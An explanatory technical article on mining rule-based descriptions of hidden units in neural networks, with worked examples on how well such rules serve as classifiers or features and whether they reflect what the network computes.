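# Mined neuron descriptions as local classifiers and features: when they work and whether they are faithful to the network

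## What is a mined neuron description, and how could it be reused?

A mined neuron description is a rule that a data-mining algorithm finds for a hidden unit, or a small group of hidden units, in a neural network. The rule is true for nearly the same inputs that put the units' activations in certain ranges. For example, in a network that diagnoses dementia, one unit's activation lies between 0 and 0.485 for nearly the same patients who score between 1 and 10 on a clinical dementia rating (Mihelčić, Grubišić and Keber, 2025, *A redescription mining framework for post-hoc explaining and relating deep learning models*).

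Researchers mine such rules to learn what a unit responds to. A rule that picks out mostly patients with one diagnosis could also serve as a small classifier, and its yes-or-no answer could become an input to another model. Both uses depend on how well the rule predicts on new data. A rule can fit a dataset closely and still have little to do with how the network arrives at its output.

### Units, activations and the table

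A neural network consists of layers of simple computing elements, which the literature calls units, nodes or neurons. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts a threshold and passes the result through a non-linear function, as *NeuroRule* (2017) describes. The resulting number is the unit's activation:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ − threshold)

Units in the next layer take this number as one of their inputs. The first layer holds the network's input, and the last layer gives its output, such as a diagnosis. The units in between are called hidden units. Training sets the weights, and nobody decides beforehand what a particular hidden unit will respond to.

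After training, the weights are fixed, so a unit's activation in an ordinary classifier depends only on the input. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) writes aᵢˡ(x) for the activation of unit i in layer l on input x and defines the unit's activation distribution as the set of these values over a whole dataset.

Mining starts from a table of such values, with one row per input and one column per unit. One of the dementia networks that Mihelčić and colleagues trained has 33 input features, hidden layers of 64 and 24 units, and five outputs. They ran it on 275 patients and recorded the activations of its last hidden layer, which gives a table of 275 rows and 24 columns. A second table can hold facts about the same patients, such as test scores and blood markers. Some of these facts may be inputs to the network, and others may be background knowledge it never receives. Because the rows of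 the two tables correspond, an algorithm can search for conditions on the activations that pick out the same patients as conditions on the facts.

The ten patients below are fictional. The example network classifies patients as "impaired" or "healthy", and the table shows only one of its hidden units.

| Patient | Activation of the unit | Memory score | Doctor's diagnosis | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
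| 1 | 2.1 | 12 | impaired | impaired |
| 2 | 1.9 | 14 | impaired | impaired |
| 3 | 1.6 | 17 | impaired | impaired |
| 4 | 1.3 | 19 | impaired | impaired |
| 5 | 1.2 | 24 | healthy | impaired |
| 6 | 0.7 | 18 | impaired | healthy |
| 7 | 0.8 | 23 | impaired | impaired |
| 8 | 0.4 | 26 | healthy | healthy |
| 9 | 0.2 | 28 | healthy | healthy |
| 10 | 0.0 | 29 | healthy | healthy |

### Rules, supports and the Jaccard index

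A rule is a logical condition that is true or false of each input. It can be a single value range or property, or several combined with AND, OR and NOT. The support of a rule is the set of inputs in the dataset for which it is true. In the table, the rule "the activation is between 1.0 and 2.5" has the support {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, and the rule "the memory score is at most 20" has the support {1, 2, 3, 4, 6}.

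These two rules concern different variables and pick out almost the same patients. Such a pair is a redescription: two or more rules over different sets of variables whose supports nearly coincide. The usual measure of how nearly they coincide is the Jaccard index, also known as intersection over union (IoU). It divides the number of inputs for which all the rules are true by the number for which at least one is true:

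J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Both rules are true of patients 1 to 4, and at least one is true of patients 1 to 6, so J = 4/6, or about 0.67. J would be 1 if the two rules were true of exactly the same patients.

Two rules could share four of the ten patients by luck, so Mihelčić and colleagues also compute a p-value, the probability that unrelated rules with the same frequencies would overlap at least this much. Each rule in the example is true of half the patients. If the rules were unrelated, both would be true of any given patient with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Under the binomial distribution, the chance that they share four or more of the ten patients is then about 0.22. This is above the 0.01 cut-off used in the paper's experiments, so the toy redescription would fail.

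A redescription from the real dementia data passes easily. Its activation rule sets ranges for three units of the last hidden layer: unit 23 between 0.98 and 1.41, unit 8 between 1.14 and 2.32, and unit 21 between 0.74 and 1.61. Its other rule sets ranges for five clinical measurements, including a cognitive test score between 15 and 23. Both rules are true of 12 patients and at least one is true of 16, so J = 0.75, with a p-value below 10⁻¹².

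The Jaccard index compares rules with each other and does not involve the diagnosis. Precision and recall measure how well a rule matches a class. Precision is the share of the rule's support that belongs to the target set, and recall is the share of the target set that the rule covers. Here the target set is the six patients whom the doctor diagnosed as impaired (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7). The activation rule covers five patients, four of them impaired, so its precision is 4/5 and its recall is 4/6. The memory rule also covers five patients, all impaired, so its precision is 5/5 and its recall is 5/6. In this example, the memory score indicates the diagnosis better than the unit does, even though an algorithm may have found the memory rule while looking for a description of the unit.

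### Activation rules and input rules

An activation rule's conditions are ranges of hidden-unit activations, so applying it to a new patient requires running the network and reading off the values. An input rule has conditions on the input or on facts recorded about it, and anyone with that information can apply it without the network.

Mihelčić and colleagues report both kinds of redescription. For the dementia network, they pair activation rules with input rules. In one pair, the activation rule is that unit 21 lies between 1.4 and 3.1 and unit 2 between 5.25 and 13.97, and the input rule is that the dementia rating lies between 4 and 10. When they compare networks with each other, all the rules are activation rules. One example relates four image classifiers that differ only in the random numbers their training started from. A condition on three units of the first network picks out largely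 the same images, nearly all of them automobiles, as a condition on a single unit of the second.

That comparison also shows how closely an activation rule is tied to one trained network. Unit 24 in one of the four classifiers does not correspond to unit 24 in another, so anyone who retrains the network has to mine again. An activation rule also carries over the network's mistakes. In the toy table, the unit is active for patient 5, who is healthy, so any use of the rule will count patient 5 as impaired. But the rule cannot be wrong about the unit, because it only states the unit's value.

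An input rule is a substitute for the unit's activation, and it can be wrong. The Jaccard index measures how good a substitute it was on the data at hand. On patients from another hospital, the memory score and the activation could diverge, and no one would notice without running the network. An input rule can also look odd. Mihelčić and colleagues used a version of the language model BERT that sorts news articles by topic, and they report an input rule with conditions on the weights of three words: "target", "wednesday" and "aspx", which is a web-page format. Together with its matching activation rule, it picks out 856 articles from the network's training data, all of them business news. The researchers consider the words a reasonable fit for business articles, but "aspx" is at least as likely to mark where an article came from.

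Some activation rules involve no redescription. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) ties a concept to a range of a single unit's activations. The range is the mean activation over inputs with that concept, plus or minus τ standard deviations. For the impaired patients in the toy table, the mean is 1.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.52. With τ = 1, the range is 0.88 to 1.92, which excludes patient 1, whose activation is the highest of all. *Prophecy* (2025), a tool that infers properties of a network from its activations, can use the activation values or only whether each unit is on or off. Fischer, Olah and Vreeken (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, mine rules of the form X → Y, where X and Y are sets of neurons in different layers. Such a rule goes only from X to Y, whereas the rules of a redescription should be true of the same inputs, so that each implies the other.

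### Two ways to reuse a rule

A local classifier is a rule that predicts a class for the inputs it covers and makes no prediction for the rest. Suppose a clinic uses the memory rule from the toy table, "if the memory score is at most 20, predict impaired". The rule predicts "impaired" for a new patient with a score of 15 but makes no prediction for one with a score of 25, so the clinic has to decide that case by other means. On the ten patients, the rule makes five predictions, all correct. The activation rule would also make five predictions, one of them wrong.

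Applying an activation rule requires running the network, which already gives an output for every patient. The rule is therefore worth using as a local classifier only if it is more reliable than that output on the patients it covers, or if it predicts something the network doesn't output. An input rule has the simpler advantage that the clinic can use it without the network.

Local classifiers can give conflicting predictions when several are used together. If we add the rule "if the activation is at most 0.8, predict healthy" to the memory rule, patient 6 receives both predictions. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2026) study this ambiguity in *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations*. CFIRE is an algorithm that builds a compact set of rules from explanations of individual predictions. They address the ambiguity by removing rules that contribute little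 or conflict with others.

A mined feature is a yes-or-no column that records whether a mined rule is true and serves as input to another model. Suppose the same clinic wants to predict who will need care at home within a year, and has a decision tree that uses age and living situation. It could add a column for the activation rule, with the entries 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 for the ten patients, and retrain the tree. This column would give the tree something the network learned from its own training data. A column for the memory rule would restate a fact the clinic already has. A tree given the raw memory score could find the threshold of 20 by itself, though a rule that joins five conditions would be harder for it to find.

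Mihelčić and colleagues write that redescriptions and their rules "can potentially be used as novel features, or as local classifiers". Elsewhere they state more confidently that redescriptions can improve the predictive performance of interpretable models such as decision trees, citing an earlier paper by Mihelčić and Tomislav Šmuc, *Rules, Subgroups and Redescriptions as Features in Classification Tasks*. They remain cautious about classifiers, and call the redescriptions of the four image networks "potentially good local predictors" because each picks out images of almost a single class. The automobile redescription, for example, is true of 3,670 training images, of which 3,669 show automobiles and one shows an airplane. These counts include only images on which the rules of all four networks are true. A classifier made from just one of the four rules would cover more images, but the paper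 does not give its precision.

The paper tests neither use. Its experiments count how many units the method can describe, compare trained networks with untrained ones, and measure how well whole sets of rules reproduce a network's predictions. None compares a single mined rule to an alternative classifier, and none trains another model both with and without mined columns. A follow-up that does so is hard to find. dblp's *Matej Mihelcic*, a bibliography of the first author's publications, lists the framework only as a preprint and contains no later paper on describing neural networks, but it was last updated on 6 July 2025. The paper with Šmuc on features dates from 2022, so it cannot have tested rules from the 2025 framework.

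### Three questions about the same rule

Anyone who wants to reuse a mined description, or to learn about the network from it, has to keep three questions apart.

- Match with the unit: is the rule true on the same inputs on which the unit's activation lies in the stated range?
- Fidelity: how often does the rule, or a set of rules, give the same output as the network?
- Faithfulness: to what degree does the description reflect what the network computes and uses, beyond matching it on a dataset?

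The memory rule in the toy table matches the unit with a Jaccard index of 0.67. Measuring fidelity requires an output for every patient, so we take the rule to predict "impaired" when it is true and "healthy" when it is false. It then disagrees with the network on patients 5, 6 and 7, so its fidelity is 7 out of 10. Compared with the doctor's diagnoses, the rule is wrong only about patient 7, so it is right for 9 of the 10 patients, while the network is right for 8. A clinic could reasonably prefer the rule to the network, even though the rule is a mediocre description of the network.

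The table doesn't show whether the rule is faithful to the network. The network might receive only brain scans, not the memory score, and the rule would still match the unit if scans and scores are correlated. The unit might also have no influence on the output. Testing for that influence requires an intervention, which means setting an activation to a chosen value while the network runs and observing how the output changes. If the network still labels patient 1 "impaired" after someone sets the unit to zero, that output did not depend on the unit's high activation.

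Mihelčić and colleagues sometimes infer faithfulness from a match without this step. Of the 16 patients in their redescription with J = 0.75, eight were diagnosed with early cognitive impairment, seven with late cognitive impairment and one with Alzheimer's disease. From these diagnoses and the ranges of the clinical measurements, they deduce that the three units, at those activations, are mainly involved in detecting early and late impairment. The data show that the activations occur in such patients, but the paper reports no intervention on the three units that would support the claim about the network's computation, that it uses these activations for detection.

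## How are the descriptions found?

All the mining methods start from recorded activations. They differ in what their rules may contain and in the score used to choose which rules to keep. The score matters most for reuse, because we can't rely on the chosen rules to have properties that the score doesn't measure.

### One unit in ExItNeRdoM

Mihelčić and colleagues call their framework ExItNeRdoM, short for "explaining and interpreting (deep) neural models using redescription mining". It takes two or more tables with matching rows, here the activations and clinical data for the 275 dementia patients, and goes through the units one by one. For unit 9, mentioned earlier, the activation range from 0 to 0.485 matches dementia ratings from 1 to 10. Mihelčić and colleagues report only this result for unit 9, so some of the intermediate numbers have to be calculated from it.

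The algorithm first cuts the unit's range of activations into bins of equal width. The Freedman–Diaconis rule, a standard formula for drawing histograms, sets the width:

width = 2 × IQR / n^(1/3)

Here n is the number of inputs, and IQR is the interquartile range, the width of the range that holds the middle half of the values. If the interval from 0 to 0.485 is one bin, the IQR of unit 9 is about 1.58. Another rule for unit 9 has an upper limit of 3.3, so the unit probably has about seven bins. Mihelčić and colleagues gave the bins equal widths rather than equal numbers of inputs, because bins with equal numbers could group inputs from several rare classes together. The algorithm can merge the highest bins when only a few inputs have high activations.

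Each bin is both a simple activation rule and a class label. The algorithm labels each patient with the bin that contains their activation of unit 9, then trains a decision tree to predict this label from the clinical table. A decision tree splits the patients by a condition on one variable, such as "the dementia rating is below 1", and then splits each group again. ExItNeRdoM uses predictive clustering trees, a more general kind of decision tree that treats each node as a cluster of similar inputs and can predict several labels at once. It can also train a few supplementary trees on random subsets of the variables, which makes the rules more varied.

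Each path from the top of a tree to one of its nodes becomes an input rule, with the conditions along the path joined by AND. For unit 9, the useful path involves only the dementia rating and gives the range from 1 to 10. Other paths are longer, and a tree can be eight levels deep in the settings that Mihelčić and colleagues publish.

The algorithm then pairs the bin rules with the tree rules and computes the Jaccard index of each pair. For unit 9, 125 patients satisfy both rules and the index is 0.828. About 125 / 0.828 ≈ 151 patients therefore satisfy at least one rule, and 26 of them are exceptions that satisfy only one. That is about one exception for every five patients who satisfy both, though Mihelčić and colleagues call the number of exceptions very small.

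A pair also has to pass three filters:

- The Jaccard index must reach a minimum, which is 0.3 in the experiments that describe layers and between 0.5 and 0.8 in the others.
- The p-value must be at most 0.01.
- The support must contain at least 10 inputs and at most 80% of the data, which here means between 10 and 220 patients.

Unit 9 passes easily. The supports of its two rules add up to 125 + 151 = 276 patients, and a large overlap by chance is most likely if each rule is true of 138 patients. Even then, unrelated rules would share only about 69 patients on average, and the probability that they share 125 or more is below 10⁻¹¹.

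Next, the algorithm tries to widen the activation rule by adding another bin with OR. It keeps the wider rule if the Jaccard index improves or stays the same. This test is more lenient than it looks. Suppose that a share f of the patients in the new bin satisfy the input rule. These patients were already in the union and now join the intersection, while the rest of the bin enlarges the union. The index rises whenever

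f / (1 − f) > J, which is the same as f > J / (1 + J)

For unit 9, the threshold is 0.828 / 1.828 ≈ 0.45, so the algorithm would accept a bin in which just over half of the patients have a dementia rating outside the range from 1 to 10. Adding such a bin would make the rule catch more of the impaired patients, but a patient who satisfied it would be less likely to be impaired. The published rule stops at 0.485, so the next bin probably did not meet even this threshold.

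The redescription is now complete if there are only two tables. For each additional table, such as the activations of a second network on the same patients, the algorithm trains a tree to predict whether a patient belongs to the support of the existing pair. It then adds the tree rule that gives the highest Jaccard index for the whole group. Each added rule can only shrink the intersection and enlarge the union, so the index never rises. The average index is 0.66 for the dementia network and its clinical table, 0.48 across three digit classifiers and 0.39 across four image classifiers, although these experiments also differ in their data.

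One of the redescriptions of the three digit classifiers has a support of 784 images and an index of 0.612. The index is the support as a share of the union, so the union contains 784 / 0.612 ≈ 1,281 images, of which about 497 are exceptions. Mihelčić and colleagues report around 304 exceptions, which is 784 × (1 − 0.612), but that calculation treats the index as a share of the support.

So far the activation rule contains only one unit per table. The last step searches for combinations of unit 9 with other units. The algorithm uses rules from one table as labels for a tree on the other table, then uses that tree's rules as labels for a new tree on the first table. Researchers in redescription mining call this alternation. ExItNeRdoM adds the constraint that every redescription must contain the chosen unit, and it returns two lists per unit, one for the unit alone and one for its combinations.

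These lists can be very long. For a digit classifier with 100 units in the layer, ExItNeRdoM produced 314,473 redescriptions. For the dementia network, it produced 295 and described 18 of the 24 units individually. Of two older redescription miners, ReReMi described only nine units individually and GCLUS-RM only four. But ReReMi's redescriptions were more accurate, with an average Jaccard index of 0.94, because it reports the best matches anywhere in the data and does not try to cover every unit. The exhaustive search is also slow. The experiment with four image classifiers took 14 days on 30 processor threads.

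Neither the diagnosis nor the network's output plays any part in finding the rule for unit 9. Mihelčić and colleagues use the output in a separate procedure that selects redescriptions to explain predictions. For each class, it repeatedly picks the redescription with the highest score:

score = (c + J + 2 × precision) / 4

Here c is the number of newly covered inputs divided by the number still uncovered, and precision is measured against the class the network predicts. A redescription is therefore scored on whether it is true when the network predicts a certain class, not on whether its units cause that prediction.

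### Combinations of labelled concepts

A dementia rating is already a column in the data, but photographs have no such columns, so researchers use image collections in which people have outlined and named objects, parts and colours. Network Dissection, an earlier method, describes a unit by the one concept whose outlines best overlap with the places where the unit is most active. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended this to formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" for one unit.

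Mu and Andreas studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of an image classifier that recognises scenes. Each unit has a separate activation for each region of the image. They enlarged this map of activations to the size of the image and marked the pixels with the highest 0.5% of the unit's activations over the whole dataset. A formula marks the pixels whose labels make it true. The IoU of the two sets measures how well the formula matches the unit. This score counts pixels, whereas ExItNeRdoM counts whole inputs.

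There are too many possible formulas over 1,105 concepts to try them all, so Mu and Andreas use beam search, which keeps a short list of candidates at every step. The search starts from the single concepts with the highest IoU. It extends each candidate by one concept, trying every concept and every connective, and keeps the ten best formulas. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a fixed length. For unit 106, the best single concept is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The IoU rises to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The final formula includes pitches, courts and baseball fields and excludes football fields, so "bullring" was a misleading name for a unit that responds to sports grounds in general.

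Averaged over all units, IoU rises from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Part of this gain is automatic, since a longer formula has more ways to fit the same pixels. Even at 0.099, the unit and the formula overlap on only about a tenth of the pixels that either one marks. Mu and Andreas suggest that the remaining mismatch could come from noisy activations, errors by the units, or concepts the dataset doesn't label.

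They applied the same search to a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The inputs are whole sentence pairs, the concepts are mostly words and parts of speech, and a unit counts as active whenever its activation is above zero. This version is closer to ExItNeRdoM because each formula is either true or false of an input. The IoU kept rising as formulas grew past 30 concepts, but formulas that long hardly help a reader.

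The cut-off at the highest 0.5% leaves most of a unit's activations without a description. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) instead divides all of the unit's non-zero activations into five ranges using k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby values. It then searches for the formula of up to three concepts with the highest IoU in each range. One unit responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different strengths, so a single rule about it would describe only one range of its activations.

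The original method needed more than an hour for one search, which is too slow to run five per unit. La Rosa and colleagues use the sizes and outlines of a formula's concepts to estimate the highest IoU the formula could have. The search skips formulas whose estimate is too low and computes the exact IoU only for the rest. This cuts the average number of exact computations per unit from 39,656 to 129 and the time to under two minutes. The search still finds the best formula within the beam.

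The results for the five ranges also show that a high score does not guarantee a meaningful formula. The average IoU falls from 0.27 for the lowest range to 0.09 for the highest, but the formulas for the lowest range are often strings of colours such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues got similar formulas for all ranges when they ran the search on untrained networks, so they treat them as defaults that appear when the activations carry no particular meaning. In a trained network whose units cannot go below zero, 93% of the lowest ranges had a default formula, compared with 37% of the second-lowest and at most 1% of the others.

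An uninformative range can score so well partly because large sets overlap easily. If an activation range and a formula are independent and each cover half of all pixels, they share a quarter of the pixels and together cover three quarters, so their IoU is 0.33. ExItNeRdoM's p-value would detect such a pair, but plain IoU doesn't correct for chance.

Beam search has another weakness, because it can never return to a candidate it has dropped. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, present a search that is certain to find the formula with the highest IoU. They begin by splitting the IoU into counts:

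IoU = (I₁ + I₂) / (N + E₁ + E₂)

N is the number of pixels in the activation range. I₁ and I₂ count the pixels inside the range that satisfy the formula, and E₁ and E₂ count the pixels outside the range that satisfy it. Subscript 1 refers to pixels with exactly one label, and subscript 2 to pixels with several.

The split helps because two different concepts never share a pixel that has only one label, so the counts for these pixels add up under OR and drop to zero under AND. For pixels with several labels, the algorithm computes the largest and smallest possible counts without comparing the images. Together, the counts for both kinds of pixels give an upper and a lower limit for the IoU that a partial formula can reach after further extension. The algorithm always extends the formula with the highest upper limit next and discards every formula whose upper limit is below another formula's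 lower limit. When no formulas are left to extend, the best formula found is guaranteed to be optimal.

The guarantee assumes that a concept appears only once in a formula, that the formula grows by one concept at a time, and that no connective makes a formula true where both of its parts are false. It also holds only for formulas up to a chosen length, usually three concepts. On a dataset with 1,198 concepts that often overlap, the search took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly as long as ordinary beam search.

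La Rosa and Gilpin used this dataset to measure how often beam search misses the best formula. It missed the best formula for 9% of the units in a ResNet, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet, three standard image classifiers. The loss in IoU was small. Among the ResNet units where the two searches disagreed, the average IoU was 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the optimal search. A better search therefore does little to raise scores in this setting, which are low mainly because of the available labels and the chosen activation range.

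Two search methods can return different formulas with the same score. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", and the optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". Both have the same IoU because no image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room. On a new image that does, the first formula would be false at the ball pit and the second would be true. IoU can't be used to choose between them, so anyone who reuses either formula as a classifier is relying on an arbitrary choice.

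### Choosing a whole set of rules

ExItNeRdoM and compositional explanations score each rule mainly by how well it matches its target. ExplaiNN, the algorithm of Fischer and colleagues, instead scores the rule set as a whole, so each rule has to add something to the others. Its rules have the form X → Y, where X and Y are sets of units in two layers. It records only whether each unit is active, so it loses the activation ranges that matter in ExItNeRdoM.

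The score follows the minimum description length principle: the best rule set is the one that allows someone to transmit the activation table in the fewest bits, including the bits needed to write down the rules. Suppose that a dataset has 1,000 inputs and a unit y is active on 100 of them. Without any rule, stating which 100 inputs these are takes log₂ C(1000, 100) ≈ 464 bits, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. Now suppose that another unit x is also active on 100 inputs and y is active on 95 of those. If the receiver already has the column for x, the rule x → y reduces the cost of y to

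log₂ C(100, 95) + log₂ C(1000, 5) ≈ 26 + 43 = 69 bits

The first term is for specifying which of x's 100 inputs also activate y, and the second is for locating y's other five activations. The rule itself takes some bits to describe, but far fewer than the 395 it saves. A second rule that predicts the same 95 activations would save almost nothing, so adding it would make the total description longer.

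ExplaiNN searches greedily. It starts with no rules between units, then adds those that save the most bits and merges rules with similar left-hand sides, as long as the total number of bits falls. A rule can require all units on its left-hand side to be active, any one of them, or a number in between. This flexibility makes rules less sensitive to noise. In Fischer and colleagues' experiments, ExplaiNN found between a few hundred and 3,000 rules.

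The direction of these rules affects whether they can be reused as classifiers. Fischer and colleagues start from the output layer, so X can be a group of dog breeds and Y a group of units in the last hidden layer. The rule then means that these units are usually active when the input shows one of these breeds. A classifier needs the opposite rule, from active units to the breed, which may not hold because the same units may also be active for many other animals.

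For graph networks, the mined rules do go from active units to a class. A graph network takes a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and each layer computes a list of activations for every node from the node's surroundings. *On GNN explanability with activation rules*, by Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, studies networks that sort graphs into two classes. Its method, INSIDE-GNN, looks for units that are active together at some node in graphs that the network puts in the same class. In the paper's toy example, two units are active together in two of four graphs, and the network puts both graphs in the same class.

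INSIDE-GNN rates a rule by how surprising it is. A background model gives the probability that each unit is active at each node, and the information content of a rule is the sum of −log₂ of these probabilities over the rule's units, taken at the most surprising node of each graph in its support. For the toy rule this is

−log₂ 0.72 − log₂ 0.34 − log₂ 0.99 − log₂ 0.47 ≈ 3.13 bits

The method weighs this number against the length of the rule, since a rule with many units is harder to understand. After choosing a rule, it updates the background model so that the activations the rule describes are no longer surprising and a near-copy of the rule would score low. Once the set is complete, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues describe the nodes that satisfy each activation rule in terms of the graph, for example by a pattern of connected nodes.

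### What the methods optimise

| Method | What it looks for | What it optimises | Role of the network's output in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExItNeRdoM (Mihelčić and colleagues) | Activation ranges and matching rules in other tables | Jaccard index, with filters for p-value and support | None, unless the output is one of the tables |
| Compositional explanations (Mu and Andreas) | A formula of concepts for a unit's highest activations | IoU | None |
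| Clustered Compositional Explanations (La Rosa and colleagues) | A formula for each of five activation ranges | IoU within each range | None |
| Optimal search (La Rosa and Gilpin) | The best formula up to a fixed length | IoU, with a proof of optimality | None |
| ExplaiNN (Fischer and colleagues) | A set of rules between layers | Number of bits for the rules and the activation table | Classes can form one side of a rule |
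| INSIDE-GNN (Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues) | Units that are active together, and a class | Information content, weighed against rule length | The predicted class is the right-hand side of the rule |

None of these objectives includes the network's weights, an intervention or a measure of how much a unit affects the output. A unit's incoming weights influence the objectives indirectly, because they help determine its activation. But the unit affects the output through its outgoing weights. If someone set all the outgoing weights of unit 9 in the dementia network to zero, the unit would no longer influence the diagnosis. Its activations and the clinical table would stay the same, so ExItNeRdoM would find the same redescription, with the same Jaccard index of 0.828.

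ExplaiNN and INSIDE-GNN can include the network's output, so they would detect such a change if it altered that output. But they record only which activations and outputs occur together. Both methods could therefore link a unit to a class because it is active for nearly all inputs of that class, even if it has no influence on the output.

Some of these researchers look at weights or make interventions, but only after the search. Mu and Andreas read the weights between a unit and each class, then edit inputs to see whether the prediction changes. Fischer and colleagues set weights to zero for the units that their rules link to a class. La Rosa and colleagues hide everything in an image except the regions that match a formula and compare the unit's activations before and after. This tests whether those regions are enough to produce the unit's activation, but not how the activation affects the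 network's output.

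## How good a classifier is a rule with a high match score?

A mined rule usually comes with a Jaccard index because most of the searches use it as their score. To use the rule as a classifier, someone needs its precision and recall for a class. The Jaccard index constrains both if it measures the rule's overlap with that class. In most redescriptions, it measures the rule's overlap with a range of a unit's activation instead, so it constrains precision and recall for the class less tightly.

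### What a score allows

Let A be the support of a rule, T the target set and I the number of inputs they share. Precision is then P = I/|A| and recall is R = I/|T|. The union of the two sets contains |A| + |T| − I inputs, because adding the two sizes counts the shared inputs twice. So J = I / (|A| + |T| − I), and turning this fraction upside down gives

1/J = |A|/I + |T|/I − 1 = 1/P + 1/R − 1

When J = 0.75, precision P and recall R satisfy 1/P + 1/R = 2.33. If they are equal, both are 0.86. If one is 1, the other is 0.75, and neither can be lower than J. In a clinic with 100 impaired patients, a rule with J = 0.75 might find 75 of them with no false alarms, or find all 100 and raise 33 false alarms. J alone can't be used to tell these rules apart, although a clinic would use them very differently.

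The index also does not correct for how common the class is. If 75% of the clinic's patients are impaired, a rule that is true of every patient has J = 0.75, even though it cannot distinguish impaired patients from the others.

### From the input rule to the unit to the class

The target set of a mined input rule is the set of inputs that put a unit's activation in a certain range. A clinic that uses the rule to predict a diagnosis relies on the rule matching the unit and the unit matching the diagnosis. Each step loses some quality, and we can calculate the maximum loss.

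Suppose we put all inputs in a random order and note the first member of each set. Two sets A and B have the same first member exactly when the first input from their union belongs to both. Every input in the union is equally likely to come first, so this happens with probability |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which is J(A, B). The probability that the first members differ is therefore 1 − J(A, B). If the first members of A and C differ, the first member of B must differ from at least one of them. It follows that

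1 − J(A, C) ≤ (1 − J(A, B)) + (1 − J(B, C))

If J is the Jaccard index of two sets, 1 − J is a distance between them and satisfies the triangle inequality. Suppose an input rule matches a unit with J = 0.75 and the unit matches a class with J = 0.80. The distance between the input rule and the class is then at most 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45, so their Jaccard index is at least 0.55.

The index can be this low. Suppose the unit is in its range for 100 inputs. The input rule is true of 75 of these and no others, the class consists of 80 of them, and the rule and the class share only 55. The input rule then has a precision of 55/75 = 0.73 and a recall of 55/80 = 0.69, even though the rule matches the unit with an index of 0.75 and the unit matches the class with an index of 0.80. If the two scores add up to 1 or less, the inequality guarantees nothing. When Mihelčić and colleagues described whole layers,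 they accepted redescriptions with an index as low as 0.3. An input rule with that score would need a unit that matches the class with an index above 0.7 for the inequality to guarantee any overlap between the rule and the class.

The result can also be much better than the guarantee. In the toy table, the memory rule matches the unit with J = 0.67, and the unit matches the doctor's diagnosis with J = 4/7 = 0.57. Together, these scores guarantee a J of only 0.24 between the memory rule and the diagnosis, but the actual value is 5/6 = 0.83. The rule and the unit disagree about patients 5 and 6, and the rule is right about both. The chain of scores is therefore useful only when nobody has labels for the class, since anyone with labels can count the rule's correct and incorrect predictions directly.

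### The published digit and image rules

Mihelčić and colleagues report such counts for several redescriptions of the three digit classifiers (trained on MNIST) and the four image classifiers (trained on CIFAR-10). Each redescription contains one activation rule per network. The first three columns of figures and the Jaccard index below are for training images. The MNIST training set has 6,742 images of the digit 1 and 6,131 of the digit 3, and the CIFAR-10 training set has 5,000 of each kind of object.

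| Class | Images for which all rules are true | Of these, in the class | Recall of all rules together | J | Images for which at least one rule is true | Lowest possible precision of a single rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 6,384 | 6,382 | 0.95 | 0.95 | about 6,720 | 0.95 |
| Digit 3 | 3,442 | 3,442 | 0.56 | 0.64 | about 5,380 | 0.64 |
| Automobile | 3,670 | 3,669 | 0.73 | 0.67 | about 5,480 | 0.67 |
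| Frog | 2,953 | 2,950 | 0.59 | 0.63 | about 4,690 | 0.63 |
| Ship | 4,119 | 4,103 | 0.82 | 0.63 | about 6,540 | 0.63 |
| Truck | 3,240 | 3,237 | 0.65 | 0.60 | about 5,400 | 0.60 |
| Horse | 3,529 | 3,493 | 0.70 | 0.63 | about 5,600 | 0.62 |

The automobile redescription finds 73% of the automobiles with almost perfect precision, but only when all four rules are applied together, which requires running all four networks on every image.

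A rule from one of the networks covers the whole intersection, so it covers at least the same 3,669 automobiles. In the worst case, it also covers every other image in the union, and none of those shows an automobile. The union contains 3,670 / 0.67 ≈ 5,480 images, so the rule's precision is at least 3,669 / 5,480 ≈ 0.67. In general, the precision of a single rule is at least J times the precision of the intersection.

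The four automobile rules can't all be this bad. An image outside the intersection satisfies at most three of them, so the rules average at most three quarters of 1,810 extra images, or about 1,360. If each rule had the same number of extra images, each would have a precision of at least 0.73.

The automobile rules can't all be as good as their intersection either. Their union contains 5,480 images, but there are only 5,000 automobiles, so at least 480 of those images show something else. At least one of the four rules must be true of 120 or more of these 480 images, while the intersection is true of only one. The union of the ship rules contains at least 1,500 images without a ship, so at least one of those four rules has a precision of 0.93 or lower, even if it finds every ship. We can't tell from the published figures where a given rule falls between these limits.

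The digit 1 is the exception. Its index is so high that each of its three rules must have precision and recall of about 0.95 or more. In one of the three networks, the rule uses only unit 140, whose activation must lie outside the range from −9.72 to 0.4. This unit alone can therefore detect the digit 1 well, at least on the training images.

These networks were trained to separate the training images by class, so their units probably separate those images more cleanly than new ones. Mihelčić and colleagues mined the rules on the test images, without using labels, and counted the classes on the training images afterwards. Although the rules were not fitted to the labels directly, they are made of activations from networks that were, which makes the rules purer.

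The examples are also unusual among the mined redescriptions. Mihelčić and colleagues selected them from a list that required an index above 0.6 on the training images, a support of at most half the data and a strong concentration in a few classes. On CIFAR-10, 3,337 of 184,380 redescriptions met these conditions, as did 4 of 295 in the dementia experiment. Many of the others may have failed only because their index was too low. Luck can't explain 3,669 automobiles among 3,670 images, so the selection casts little doubt on that result. But because the examples were selected, we can't expect an arbitrary mined rule to be as pure.

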